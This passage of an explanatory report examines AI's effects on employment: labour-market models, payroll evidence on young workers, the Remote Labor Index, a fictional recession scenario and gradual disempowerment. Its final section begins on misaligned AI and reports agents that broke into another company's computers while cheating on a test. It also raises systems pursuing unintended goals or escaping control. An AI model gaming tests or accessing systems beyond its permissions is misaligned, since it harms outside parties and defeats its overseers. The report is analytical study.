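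Restrepo thinks that enough compute could overcome most such preferences. He asks whether you would insist on a human therapist if an AI worked as well as the best in the world, knew you perfectly and was always available, or whether parents would refuse better medical care for a sick child because it came from a machine. His examples are persuasive when the customer mainly wants a result, but chess audiences still watch human players even though computers have played better for decades. However, a few stars attract most of that audience, and very few people make a living from playing chess. The preference for humans would provide work on a large scale only if it also benefited waiters, teachers and carers.

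The law can also reserve work for people. Korinek and Suh discuss "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers, which society might keep human even when machines could do them. They find that enough such jobs could keep wages growing after full automation became possible. But these jobs might become harder to defend if, for example, AI judges proved much fairer than human ones. In the model, a government that slows automation to maximise wage growth gives up little output at first, but as machines improve it eventually loses almost all the output the economy could have produced.

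Liability rules might protect fewer jobs than they seem to. A hospital may want a doctor to be responsible for a diagnosis, and the law may require a doctor's signature. But if the doctor only has to check the AI's work, one doctor could sign for thousands of patients. Requiring the doctor to spend 15 minutes with each patient would preserve more jobs, but patients or taxpayers would have to pay for that time.

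Employers may also be slow to adopt AI. Cunningham and colleagues point out that regulation or the slow spread of new methods might lead companies to keep employing people in research even after AI could do the same work at the same cost. Cost is another obstacle. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 study of tasks that computer vision could already do, which estimated that employing people would remain worthwhile for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

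General-purpose AI can spread faster than that, because a company can rent a model that already works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that people have taken up AI faster than they did personal computers, with at least 700 million using leading systems every week. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, but in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%. Many of these users have only added a tool to their existing jobs, so we can infer little from these figures about how quickly employers will replace workers.

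A delay can still help. If people work for 40 years, about 2.5% of an evenly aged workforce retires each year, so an occupation can shrink at that rate without anyone losing a job. A delay also gives investment more time to keep up with automation.

### Low pay or no job

A fall in demand for workers can reduce pay, employment or both. Employers pay less and keep more people if wages adjust freely, but they dismiss people or stop hiring if they are reluctant to cut wages. Korinek and colleagues model both this reluctance and the difficulty of moving between occupations.

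| By 2030 | Modest change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|
| Total output compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 32% higher |
| Unemployment | 0.1 percentage points higher | nearly one in five office and professional workers unemployed |

In the extreme scenario, workers' share of income also falls from 60% to 45%. Average wages still rise in every scenario under the paper's main assumptions. Workers can earn more from a smaller share if output grows enough. For example, if output grew by half while their share fell from 60% to 45%, their total income would rise by 12.5%.

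Most of this unemployment is temporary in the model, because displaced workers eventually find jobs that AI can't do. But a software engineer who has to become an electrician could still be out of work for years. The estimates may also be too low, because the model leaves out the further job losses that would follow if unemployed people spent less. The researchers give no probabilities for their scenarios, and employment figures so far don't show which scenario is closest to reality.

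The speed of the change depends partly on whether AI is limited by compute or by algorithms. Restrepo describes the two extremes. If the methods for automating a job exist but compute is scarce, employers replace workers gradually and total wages rise during the transition. If compute is plentiful but the necessary algorithm hasn't been found, a breakthrough can put a whole occupation out of work at once. The last workers with skills AI lacks may earn very high wages for a time, then see their pay drop suddenly when AI acquires those skills.

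Permanent mass unemployment requires more than cheap AI. In both Restrepo's model and Korinek and Suh's, wages fall until everyone who wants a job has one. In real labour markets, pay can fall only so far. If the legal minimum were $10 an hour, nobody could lawfully hire the carer for the 20 cents an hour her work is worth. Even without a minimum wage, she might reasonably refuse the job if benefits, savings or relatives could support her.

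Besides paying wages, employers have to train people, supervise them, insure them and correct their mistakes. If this costs more than 20 cents for each hour the carer works, hiring her loses money even if she works for nothing.

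## What do employment figures show so far?

Up to mid-2026, American employment figures showed no widespread job loss from AI. They did show fewer people in their early twenties working in jobs that AI can help with, such as programming and customer service, mainly because employers had hired fewer of them. Economists disagree about how much of this decline was due to AI.

### The missing young workers

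The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study of records from ADP, a large payroll company. The main sample covers the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month.

The researchers measure each occupation's exposure to AI mainly with scores that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. GPT-4 rated each occupation's tasks. A task counts fully if a language model could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if the model would need extra software to do so. If a model could do this alone for four of an occupation's ten tasks, and with extra software for another four, the occupation scores 0.6. The score measures what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it. As a check, the researchers looked at which occupations' tasks people bring to Claude, and found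 much the same pattern.

The study sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and tracked employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. By June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two most exposed groups had fallen by about 11%, while the number in the other three had risen by about 10%. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs at the start, there were now about 89, which is 19% fewer than the roughly 110 there would have been if those jobs had grown as fast as the rest. This 19% gap is the study's best-known figure, but it doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. A year earlier, the gap was 15%.

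Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, which is evidence against a general fall in demand as the cause. A fall in demand for software, for example, would probably hurt programmers of all ages.

The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Claude. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people mostly work through tasks with it. New graduates have plenty of textbook knowledge but little that comes from practice, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at replacing the textbook kind.

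### Why total employment barely moved

Total employment in the ADP sample rose by about 6% over the same period, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4%. Young workers are too few to change the total much. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, a monthly tracker based on the same payroll data, people aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in November 2022. A little over half of them worked in the two most exposed groups, so young workers in those groups made up roughly 4% of all employees. An 11% fall in their employment removes less than 0.5% of all jobs.

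Employers can reduce the number of workers aged 22 to 25 without dismissing anyone, because about a quarter of them turn 26 each year. In the ADP data, the rate at which young people left their employers fell at least as much in the jobs most exposed to AI as in the least exposed ones, so the employment gap between them opened because hiring fell.

Base pay barely diverged between jobs more and less exposed to AI, perhaps because employers are slow to change salaries. The data also leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

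### Was it remote work?

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that remote work could explain much of the decline. It uses data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Many jobs that AI can help with can also be done from home, so a study that looks only at AI may wrongly attribute the effects of remote work to AI. When Lambert and Schindler estimated the two effects together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and often couldn't be distinguished from zero.

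Remote work could plausibly hurt beginners. The Irish Times' *What if remote working, not AI, is to blame for weak junior hiring?* (2026) explains that they need more supervision and learn by watching experienced colleagues. Working from home makes both harder.

The timing also counts against AI as the original cause. The Harvard economist David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release. Even in September 2023, only 3.7% of American firms told the Census Bureau they used AI, according to Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment*. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York reached a similar conclusion to Lambert and Schindler's. According to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a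 job* (2026), it found that companies were less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in young workers' unemployment.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that remote work made little difference in their own data. Young workers also lost ground in AI-exposed jobs that mostly can't be done from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When they copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. The disagreement therefore probably comes from the data. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements and identified junior staff by role, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records and identified them by age.

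Both explanations could be partly right. Deming argues that remote work put routine office tasks into machine-readable form, which made them easier to hand over to AI later.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

Rising American interest rates from March 2022 may also have reduced employment, as may cutbacks at technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic. The Stanford researchers tested such explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in other respects. The table shows how much employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed fifth, at firms that ADP has tracked since 2018.

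| What the comparison allows for | Relative fall, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points |
| All three together | 8.0 points |

Accounting for sensitivity to interest rates hardly changes the result, and the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. However, the measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it could miss an effect on office work.

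Over-hiring explains some of the earlier change. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic, then fell about 30 points from its peak in mid-2020. The first 13 points of that fall had roughly reversed the rise by November 2022, and the other 17 took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level. The estimate is only slightly smaller without technology firms and hardly changes without computer occupations.

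Education is the biggest problem for the AI explanation. Controlling for education halves the estimate, and with all three controls the margin of error runs from a fall of about 19 points to a rise of about 3. Schooling during the pandemic may have left graduates less prepared, which would make education a rival explanation. But AI may be replacing the skills universities teach, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. These data can't show which is true, because hardly any of the occupations least exposed to AI employ many graduates.

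The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over three years for young people with and without degrees. Since graduates are much more likely to work in jobs exposed to AI, the institute doubts that AI is the main cause. This is a fair objection to blaming AI for all of the weakness in the job market. It applies less to the Stanford result, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found a gap between more and less exposed jobs among occupations that employ few graduates.

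AI explains the recent widening more convincingly than the first declines. In a February 2026 update that used a different method and the broadest set of controls, the fall in exposed jobs became statistically significant only in 2024. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab says other factors probably caused the earlier declines.

### Studies that find little change

National surveys show a weaker pattern than the ADP data. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths for young workers was 13.2 points in ADP's payroll sample but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The 2.2-point gap is within the survey's margin of error. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services but different ones for education, health and public administration. ADP's sample also includes few very small firms, so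 some of the missing young workers may have found jobs at companies it doesn't cover. A Census Bureau study by Lee Tucker (2026), based on government records, found a pattern by age and industry that is consistent with the Stanford one.

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, measures how quickly the mix of occupations is changing across the whole economy. If clerks fell from 20% of workers to 15% and carers rose from 10% to 15%, the mix would have changed by five percentage points. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the most vulnerable occupations should make up a smaller share of workers over time. The researchers' article for Brookings, *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, reports that the labour market was broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

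This is compatible with the Stanford study. The *Canaries Dashboard* shows far fewer young software developers and more older ones. If a firm replaces a 23-year-old programmer with a 45-year-old one, the mix of occupations stays the same.

The Yale researchers also found no change in how long people from jobs highly exposed to AI stay unemployed, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*. This is good evidence against mass layoffs in these jobs, but the measure may miss graduates looking for their first job, since they have no previous occupation.

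Researchers can test this more directly in Denmark, where they can link workers' reported AI use to records of their pay and hours. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations. They found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation, and they could rule out average effects larger than about 1%. Users reported saving around 3% of their time. But the surveys took place in 2023 and 2024, before agents could do much work on their own, so the study is weaker evidence about the systems of 2026.

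### How many firms use AI?

Slow adoption is one reason to expect small effects on employment so far. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, based on the same Census Bureau question.

The share of firms using AI gives a small bakery the same weight as a large bank, and a firm that drafts emails with a chatbot the same weight as one that has automated a department. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that surveys of workers have found close to half use AI. Neither number measures how much work AI has taken over.

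### Paying for finished work

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests whether AI can do jobs that clients have paid for. It contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork, including logos, animated advertisements, data analysis and architectural drawings. The projects took people 28.9 hours on average, though half took less than 11.5 hours. An AI agent receives the client's instructions and files. Human reviewers then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

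The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the test began in October 2025 and on 15.8% by July 2026. On 10 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to the Dutch news report *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (Welingelichte Kringen). The latest jump depends on that one model, since the next best, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 21.3%.

Some of the earlier improvement came from changes to the test. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the organisers gave newer agents better tools, a second agent to criticise their work, and larger budgets. The limit rose from $30 a project originally to $150 for Claude Fable 5. If Fable 5 had spent the full $150 on every attempt in July, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, more than the average freelancer's fee of $633. At a success rate of 41.3%, the same budget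 would bring the cost down to about $363, though a client would still have to check which results were acceptable.

Checking AI work is difficult. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. An automated judge rated two new AI models more than twice as successful as human reviewers did, so the organisers still use human reviewers.

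Longer projects were no harder for AI than shorter ones, whereas in METR's software tests longer tasks were harder. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that takes a person hours, but they fail to transcribe a piece of music that a skilled person could write down quickly. A time horizon measured on programming therefore can't predict which freelancers AI will replace.

The index also leaves out physical work, projects that require talking to the client, and work whose results take months to judge. Brand and Burnham (2026) warn in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the index's tasks are so self-contained that a high score would not mean AI can do a whole profession. An architect, for example, has to draw the plans, but also find out what a client wants, persuade the planning office and answer for mistakes.

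Freelance markets may show the effects of AI sooner than payrolls, because a client who no longer needs a freelancer can stop posting jobs. Upwork told investors in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less, according to the Chinese news report *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (虎嗅网, 2026). In the first half of the year, entry-level projects on the platform fell by 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for all projects. AI-related contracts for creative work grew by 90% in the first quarter, but average earnings per contract fell by 13%.

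By contrast, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. Both companies benefit if people see AI as a source of new work. Still, these results can be compatible with the earlier ones, since the market may have fewer small jobs for beginners and more large ones for specialists.

### Why layoff announcements are weak evidence

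Companies may blame layoffs on AI when the cause is poor sales or overhiring, because investors may prefer to hear that a company is becoming more efficient. Critics call this "AI washing". Companies may also hide AI's role in layoffs to avoid a public argument about replacing people with machines.

Amazon's job cuts show how hard it is to tell whether AI is causing layoffs. The company cut more than 30,000 jobs between October 2025 and early 2026 while investing heavily in AI, but said it wanted to reduce bureaucracy, according to Briefly's *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it*. Even if AI was the real reason, Amazon may have cut the jobs to pay for data centres rather than because AI had taken over the work.

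Layoff announcements also give a poor idea of scale. American employers lay off or discharge more than a million people in an ordinary month, for all sorts of reasons, and many of those people find new jobs. A firm that hires ten graduates instead of thirty has no layoffs to announce, so if the Stanford study is right about hiring, a count of AI layoffs would miss most of the effect.

### What the projections assume

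The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* projects that employers worldwide will create 170 million jobs and eliminate 92 million by 2030, a net gain of 78 million. It attributes 11 million of the new jobs and 9 million of the lost ones to AI and information processing together. The forecast is based on a survey of more than 1,000 large employers. It doesn't specify what AI will be able to do, so it reflects what managers expected before most of them had seen an agent work for hours on its own.

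The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected in 2025 that the number of software developers would grow by 17.9% between 2023 and 2033. It assumed that demand for software would keep growing and that AI would mainly make developers more productive. The projection would be a poor guide if AI could do nearly all of a developer's job.

Much more pessimistic forecasts assume faster progress. Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. He meant this as a forecast, whereas Korinek and colleagues gave no probability for their extreme scenario for 2030.

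After the latest Remote Labor Index results, the Center for AI Safety suggested that AI might soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people, noting that the best score had been doubling every three months. The score is a success rate and can't exceed 100%, so that pace must end soon, and the last projects AI learns to complete may be the hardest.

### Early signs of displacement

A rise in dismissals among experienced workers in jobs exposed to AI would be a much clearer sign of displacement than slow hiring of graduates. So far, the rate at which workers leave their employers has fallen across all age groups in the ADP data, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs, based on unemployment claims in California.

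The gap might also spread to older age groups. The *Canaries Dashboard* already shows faint signs of a similar pattern among workers up to age 34. If the gap reached people in their forties, poor schooling during the pandemic could no longer plausibly explain it. If it widened most in jobs that people can't do from home, remote work would be a less likely cause.

Comparing firms that use AI heavily with similar firms that don't would help even more, but the Stanford team can't do this because ADP conceals the firms' identities. They compared states instead, and found that young people's employment in the most exposed jobs had fallen furthest, by about 19%, in the states that use Claude most. Those states may also have more remote work and technology companies, which could explain some of the difference. A comparison of firms could also mislead, because a company already planning to shrink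 may buy AI for that reason.

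## Could mass job loss become a catastrophe in itself?

Mass job loss would be a global catastrophe in itself if people around the world could no longer afford to live, or if they permanently lost the power to improve their situation. A lasting economic collapse is unlikely, because the AI that replaced workers would still produce goods, and governments could tax the profits and distribute the revenue. The bigger worry is that governments might have little reason to do this once they no longer needed people's work.

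### When hardship becomes catastrophe

The political effects of unemployment can kill far more people than unemployment itself. About a quarter of American workers were unemployed in 1933. The Great Depression caused misery in many countries, but fell well short of what Bostrom counts as the devastation of civilisation, such as a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade. However, it also helped bring Hitler to power, and the war that followed killed tens of millions of people.

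People can also starve because they can't afford the food that is available. Two to three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943. The economist Amartya Sen argued that the harvest had not been exceptionally bad and that many victims were labourers whose wages had fallen far behind the price of rice, though other scholars think the food shortage was more serious than he claimed. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path in which AI pushes people out of paid work until they can't afford basic necessities. That would happen only if the job losses lasted and the people affected didn't get enough support.

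### Skills that anyone can copy

Pamlin and Armstrong (2015) suggested in *12 Risks with infinite impact* that mass unemployment could bring down the economy. Their report for the Swedish Global Challenges Foundation listed AI among twelve threats to civilisation. Developers could train an AI in a profession and copy it at will. Pamlin and Armstrong called such software "copyable human capital" and thought it might replace most of the skills that people sell through their work. Pamlin and Armstrong expected economic disruption even if AI never became vastly more intelligent than people.

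They mentioned the possibility of collapse in a single sentence and didn't explain how it would happen. Elsewhere they noted that complex systems are often stable only within certain limits and can change rapidly once pushed past them. A bank, for example, can absorb some unpaid mortgages but fails if there are too many. But nobody knows whether an economy would reach its limit at 15% unemployment or at 50%.

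### "Ghost GDP"

In February 2026, the investment research firm CitriniResearch published a more detailed account, *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), better known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". It is a fictional memo dated June 2028, which the firm calls a scenario, not a prediction. Even so, Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the market dip that week may have been the first partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

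In the scenario, companies replace office workers with AI and spend much of the savings on more AI. The workers cut their spending and take worse jobs, which pushes down wages in those jobs. A product manager who earned $180,000 a year ends up driving for Uber for $45,000. Businesses that sell to consumers lose sales, so they cut costs by replacing more of their own staff. CitriniResearch calls this a loop with "no natural brake". Output keeps growing, but because machines don't buy consumer goods, much of it becomes "Ghost GDP", which appears in the national accounts without circulating through the economy.

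In the memo's scenario, American unemployment reaches 10.2% by June 2028, and share prices fall 38% from their peak. In the financial crisis that began in 2007, unemployment reached 10% and share prices fell by more than half. The memo therefore describes a severe recession. It would become a catastrophe only if the loop kept running for years.

### Where would the money go?

Money that a company stops paying its workers goes to other people. In one of CitriniResearch's examples, a company that spent $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. Of the $30 million that employees lose, $15 million goes to AI suppliers, and the rest goes to the company's owners as profit or to its customers through lower prices.

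Total demand depends on what these people do with the money. Suppose the employees would have spent $27 million of their $30 million, and the new recipients spend only $15 million. Consumer spending then falls by $12 million. If the recipients use their savings to build data centres, that investment can replace the lost consumer spending. If the money sits idle, companies sell less and may dismiss more workers.

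In CitriniResearch's scenario, the largest cloud companies spend $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter on data centres and other equipment. That money still circulates, because it pays builders, electricians and chip makers, but much of it goes to people other than office workers, some of them in Taiwan and Korea. The scenario is better evidence that automation could move income away from office workers than that it could make total demand collapse.

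Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, argued that the real crisis was ignorance of macroeconomic fundamentals, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. Bloch (2026), in *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE BOOM*, imagined the same day in June 2028 with unemployment at 3.1%. He objected that the assumptions behind the pessimistic story had proved wrong every time they were tested over the past two centuries. CitriniResearch answers that AI, unlike earlier technology, can also do the new jobs it creates. There is little sign of the spiral so far. In the memo, the first wave of layoffs comes in early 2026, but American payroll records through June 2026 show no widespread job loss.

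Debt is a more convincing source of trouble. A financial crisis could begin even while total income was rising, because higher profits for shareholders don't pay the mortgages of programmers who have lost their jobs. CitriniResearch points out that the incomes of office workers support much of America's $13 trillion mortgage market. If many of these workers stopped paying their mortgages, banks might also stop lending to healthy businesses. But central banks can lend to banks in trouble, and governments can support borrowers, so a financial crisis need not become a permanent collapse.

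Governments could also replace the lost wages. Suppose an economy produces $100, of which workers receive $60 and the owners of capital receive $40. AI then raises output to $150 but cuts the workers' share to 20%, so workers get $30 and owners get $120. A 25% tax on the owners' income would raise $30, enough to restore the workers to $60 while leaving the owners with $90. Whether such an economy had mass poverty would therefore depend on political decisions.

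### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain why governments might make that choice. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because nothing works without human labour. AI could remove the need for that labour without any machine rebelling or any leader plotting to seize power. The process might go like this:

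1. Companies that leave decisions to AI outcompete those that insist on human approval. People stop learning skills that AI may soon replace, which speeds up the replacement.
2. Workers earn a smaller share of income, so companies have less reason to make what they want. Strikes and boycotts lose their force.
3. Governments collect more of their revenue from AI companies and less from wages. They have less to gain from educating people and keeping them healthy.
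4. Automated police and armies replace people who could refuse orders. A government no longer has to worry that soldiers will side with their families and neighbours.
5. AI drafts and interprets laws that are too complicated for most people to understand or challenge.
6. Companies use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace still more people.

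Kulveit and colleagues cite historical work suggesting that states extended education and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. They mention South Korea and Taiwan, which became democracies about two generations after their authoritarian governments invested in education. If AI replaced those workers and soldiers, a future dictatorship might have no such reason to educate its people.

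They expect a similar change in culture. An ideology that ruins its followers has usually died out with the communities that adopted it, but AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology however much it harmed people. This argument is more speculative than the one about taxes and armies, because no ideology has yet survived without human believers.

The process could leave people living comfortably on dividends or benefits but with little influence over their government or economy. Or AI companies might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until they couldn't afford necessities, which Kulveit and colleagues think could lead to extinction. They also regard comfort without influence as an enormous loss. Many people would dispute that, but people without influence couldn't protect themselves if their rulers stopped paying them.

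*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted AI progress. A depression as deep as the one CitriniResearch fears might interrupt that progress, since AI companies need customers who can pay. Gradual disempowerment is more plausible if the economy keeps growing.

### What oil states can teach

Some governments already depend largely on income from oil or other resources rather than on their citizens' work. Political scientists call these countries rentier states. Kulveit and colleagues note that people take less part in politics when they pay no taxes, and that rulers can use the resource income to keep the elite and the army loyal.

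When a government doesn't need its people, how they live depends heavily on what its rulers choose to do. Losing political power doesn't always make people poor. Qatar's citizens have little say in how the country is run, but they have free healthcare and well-paid government jobs. In Equatorial Guinea, oil made the ruling family rich and left much of the population in poverty.

Resource wealth doesn't necessarily lead to dictatorship. Norway was a democracy long before it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it remains one. Botswana has relied heavily on diamond revenue and has held multiparty elections since independence in 1966. In 2024, its voters removed the party that had governed throughout. Today's democracies would also face AI with elections and courts already in place, which is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable.

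But all four countries still need human officials, police and soldiers. Norway also taxes its citizens heavily. No government has ever been able to do without people entirely, so mass job loss may be more dangerous than even the worst oil states would lead us to expect.

### Votes, laws and shares

Governments sometimes look after people whose labour they don't need. Few pensioners work or could serve in an army, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. If elections continued to function, unemployed people could vote for generous benefits in the same way.

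Kulveit and colleagues therefore need to show that elections would stop working. The most important step in that argument is the automation of police and armies. A president who loses an election and refuses to leave needs thousands of armed people to obey him, but he would need far fewer if machines could do their work. A country that automated its offices but kept human soldiers would still have much of its protection against such a president, even with very high unemployment.

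Courts have a similar weakness, because a judge can order a government to respect people's rights but relies on officials to carry out the order. Laws could require that humans hold certain posts or approve certain decisions, but this would help only if those humans had the time and knowledge to refuse.

Owning shares could give people income and influence without a job, but many people own few or none. Even people who start out wealthy may not keep their influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge (2025), who argues that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its strong starting position. The aristocrats were still rich, but the new industries grew much faster than their rents.

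Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of economic output, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and how complicated laws have become. Their case rests mainly on history and on reasoning about incentives, and these measurements would show whether, and how far, people were losing influence.

### "We Must Act Now"

In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported nearly 2,000 signatories two days later. The four-sentence statement warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. The signatories want economists, policymakers and technology leaders to build institutions that steer AI towards complementing people.

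The signatures show that many economists take large-scale job loss seriously. They aren't evidence that it will happen, since the statement mentions job loss only as a risk, alongside major gains in living standards. The statement recommends no specific policies, as Business Standard's *Economists, tech leaders urge governments to prepare for AI job disruption* notes. Axios suggests that the organisers got such broad agreement by keeping it vague.

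The economist John Cochrane mocked the idea that policymakers should act "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad nobody had steered the steam engine, and said the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. Daron Acemoglu, who signed the economists' call to act, argued that AI needs a change of direction because the current focus on artificial general intelligence amounts to a plan to displace people from meaningful work. Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer who also signed, wanted "collective, democratic choices" rather than markets to decide the outcome, according to Associated Press' *Hundreds of economists say ‘we must act now’ on AI’s economic impact* (2026).

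Cochrane's objection is stronger against officials deciding which inventions to encourage than against preparing support for people who lose their jobs. For instance, a government could pass a law now that automatically extends benefits if unemployment rises above 8%. The law would cost almost nothing if AI created plenty of jobs. Business Standard reports that economists fear existing unemployment insurance may be inadequate if millions of office workers lose their jobs in a short time.

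### Protecting incomes and power

A policy that replaces lost income may do nothing to preserve people's political power, and could even weaken it.

| Policy | Effect on income and spending | Effect on political power |
|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance | Tops up the pay of people who move to worse jobs | Small, since it helps only while employers still need people |
| Cash transfers | Support people with or without a job | May make people more dependent on their government |
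| Public ownership of capital | Gives everyone a share of AI profits | Helps if the public really controls the investments |
| Taxes on compute or capital | Pay for the other policies | May make the government depend more on AI companies than on its people |
| Slower deployment | Gives workers and investors time to adjust | Keeps employers and governments dependent on people for longer |

*Wage insurance* suits a period when workers can still find other jobs. If it covered half of the lost pay, the product manager who became an Uber driver would receive $67,500 a year on top of her $45,000, but she would get nothing if nobody would hire her.

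Cash transfers would still work if most jobs disappeared, but they are expensive. Paying $1,000 a month to each of about 260 million American adults would cost roughly $3.1 trillion a year, about a tenth of the country's output. That would be easier to afford if AI made the economy much larger. Kulveit and colleagues warn that transfers could also shift power from citizens to the government, which would depend less on workers' taxes while more people depended on its payments.

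*Public ownership* could make the payments look less like charity. Alaska invests part of its oil revenue in a public fund and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. But the governor cut the 2016 payment by about half, so even a popular dividend in a democracy depends on politicians. Giving people their own shares would make cuts harder, though poorer people might sell theirs early.

*Taxes on capital* can raise a lot of money from profits without targeting any technology. A tax on compute would also raise money, and it would make replacing people with AI more expensive. The carer in the earlier example could earn at most 20 cents an hour in competition with AI. A tax that doubled the price of compute would raise her maximum to 40 cents, but the benefits it could fund would help her far more. The tax would also make it more expensive to use AI to look for new medicines, and some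 companies would move their data centres abroad.

*Slower deployment* addresses both problems but gives up some of AI's benefits. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the more valuable those benefits are, the harder companies will try to evade any limits. If only some countries slowed down, the strongest economies might end up being those where people had the least power. Kulveit and colleagues therefore see limits on AI mainly as a way to gain time.

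Kulveit and colleagues suggest protecting people's political power directly by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting the assets AI systems can own, and making democratic processes faster and more representative. A rule that only people may command and staff armed forces would address the danger from automated armies, but governments would be reluctant to follow it unless their rivals did too. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

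### Countries with no AI companies to tax

Most of these policies assume that a government can tax the companies that profit from AI. Many governments can't, because those companies and their data centres are abroad. In CitriniResearch's scenario, American firms replace Indian programmers with AI and cancel their contracts. India's technology services had brought in more than $200 billion a year, which helped pay for imports. The rupee falls by 18% against the dollar in four months, and by early 2028 the government is in preliminary talks with the International Monetary Fund.

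Although the example is fictional, it describes a real problem. If an American company's profits rise because it no longer pays programmers in Bangalore, the American government can tax the extra profit, but the Indian government can't. Foreign aid would have to grow enormously to make up for such losses. Official aid from rich countries totals around $200 billion a year, about the same as the income from this one Indian industry.

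Poorer countries would gain something too, since their clinics and schools could use cheap AI. Many of their people farm or do other physical work that software can't take over without robots. But cheap AI advice wouldn't give them the dollars they need to import fuel and medicine.

Governments in these countries could tax the AI services that their residents buy, though that would raise little where few people can afford them. They could also buy shares in foreign AI companies, if they had money to spare. A treaty could give every country part of the tax on AI profits, but the countries that host the companies would have to agree, and people elsewhere can't vote in the elections that decide how much tax those companies pay.

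## How could a badly designed AI cause a catastrophe?

A badly designed AI could cause a catastrophe if it pursued the wrong goal skilfully enough that people couldn't stop it in time. AI systems already pursue unintended goals on a small scale. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers while trying to cheat on a test. It is much less certain that a faulty goal would lead a more capable system to seek lasting power or escape human control.

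Developers can go wrong by leaving something out of the goal they give a system, rewarding it for looking successful, or training it on examples from which it learns a goal they didn't intend.

### A goal that leaves something out

Suppose a railway company has a budget of 100 to divide between speed and safety, and the true value of its service is:

value = √(speed × safety)

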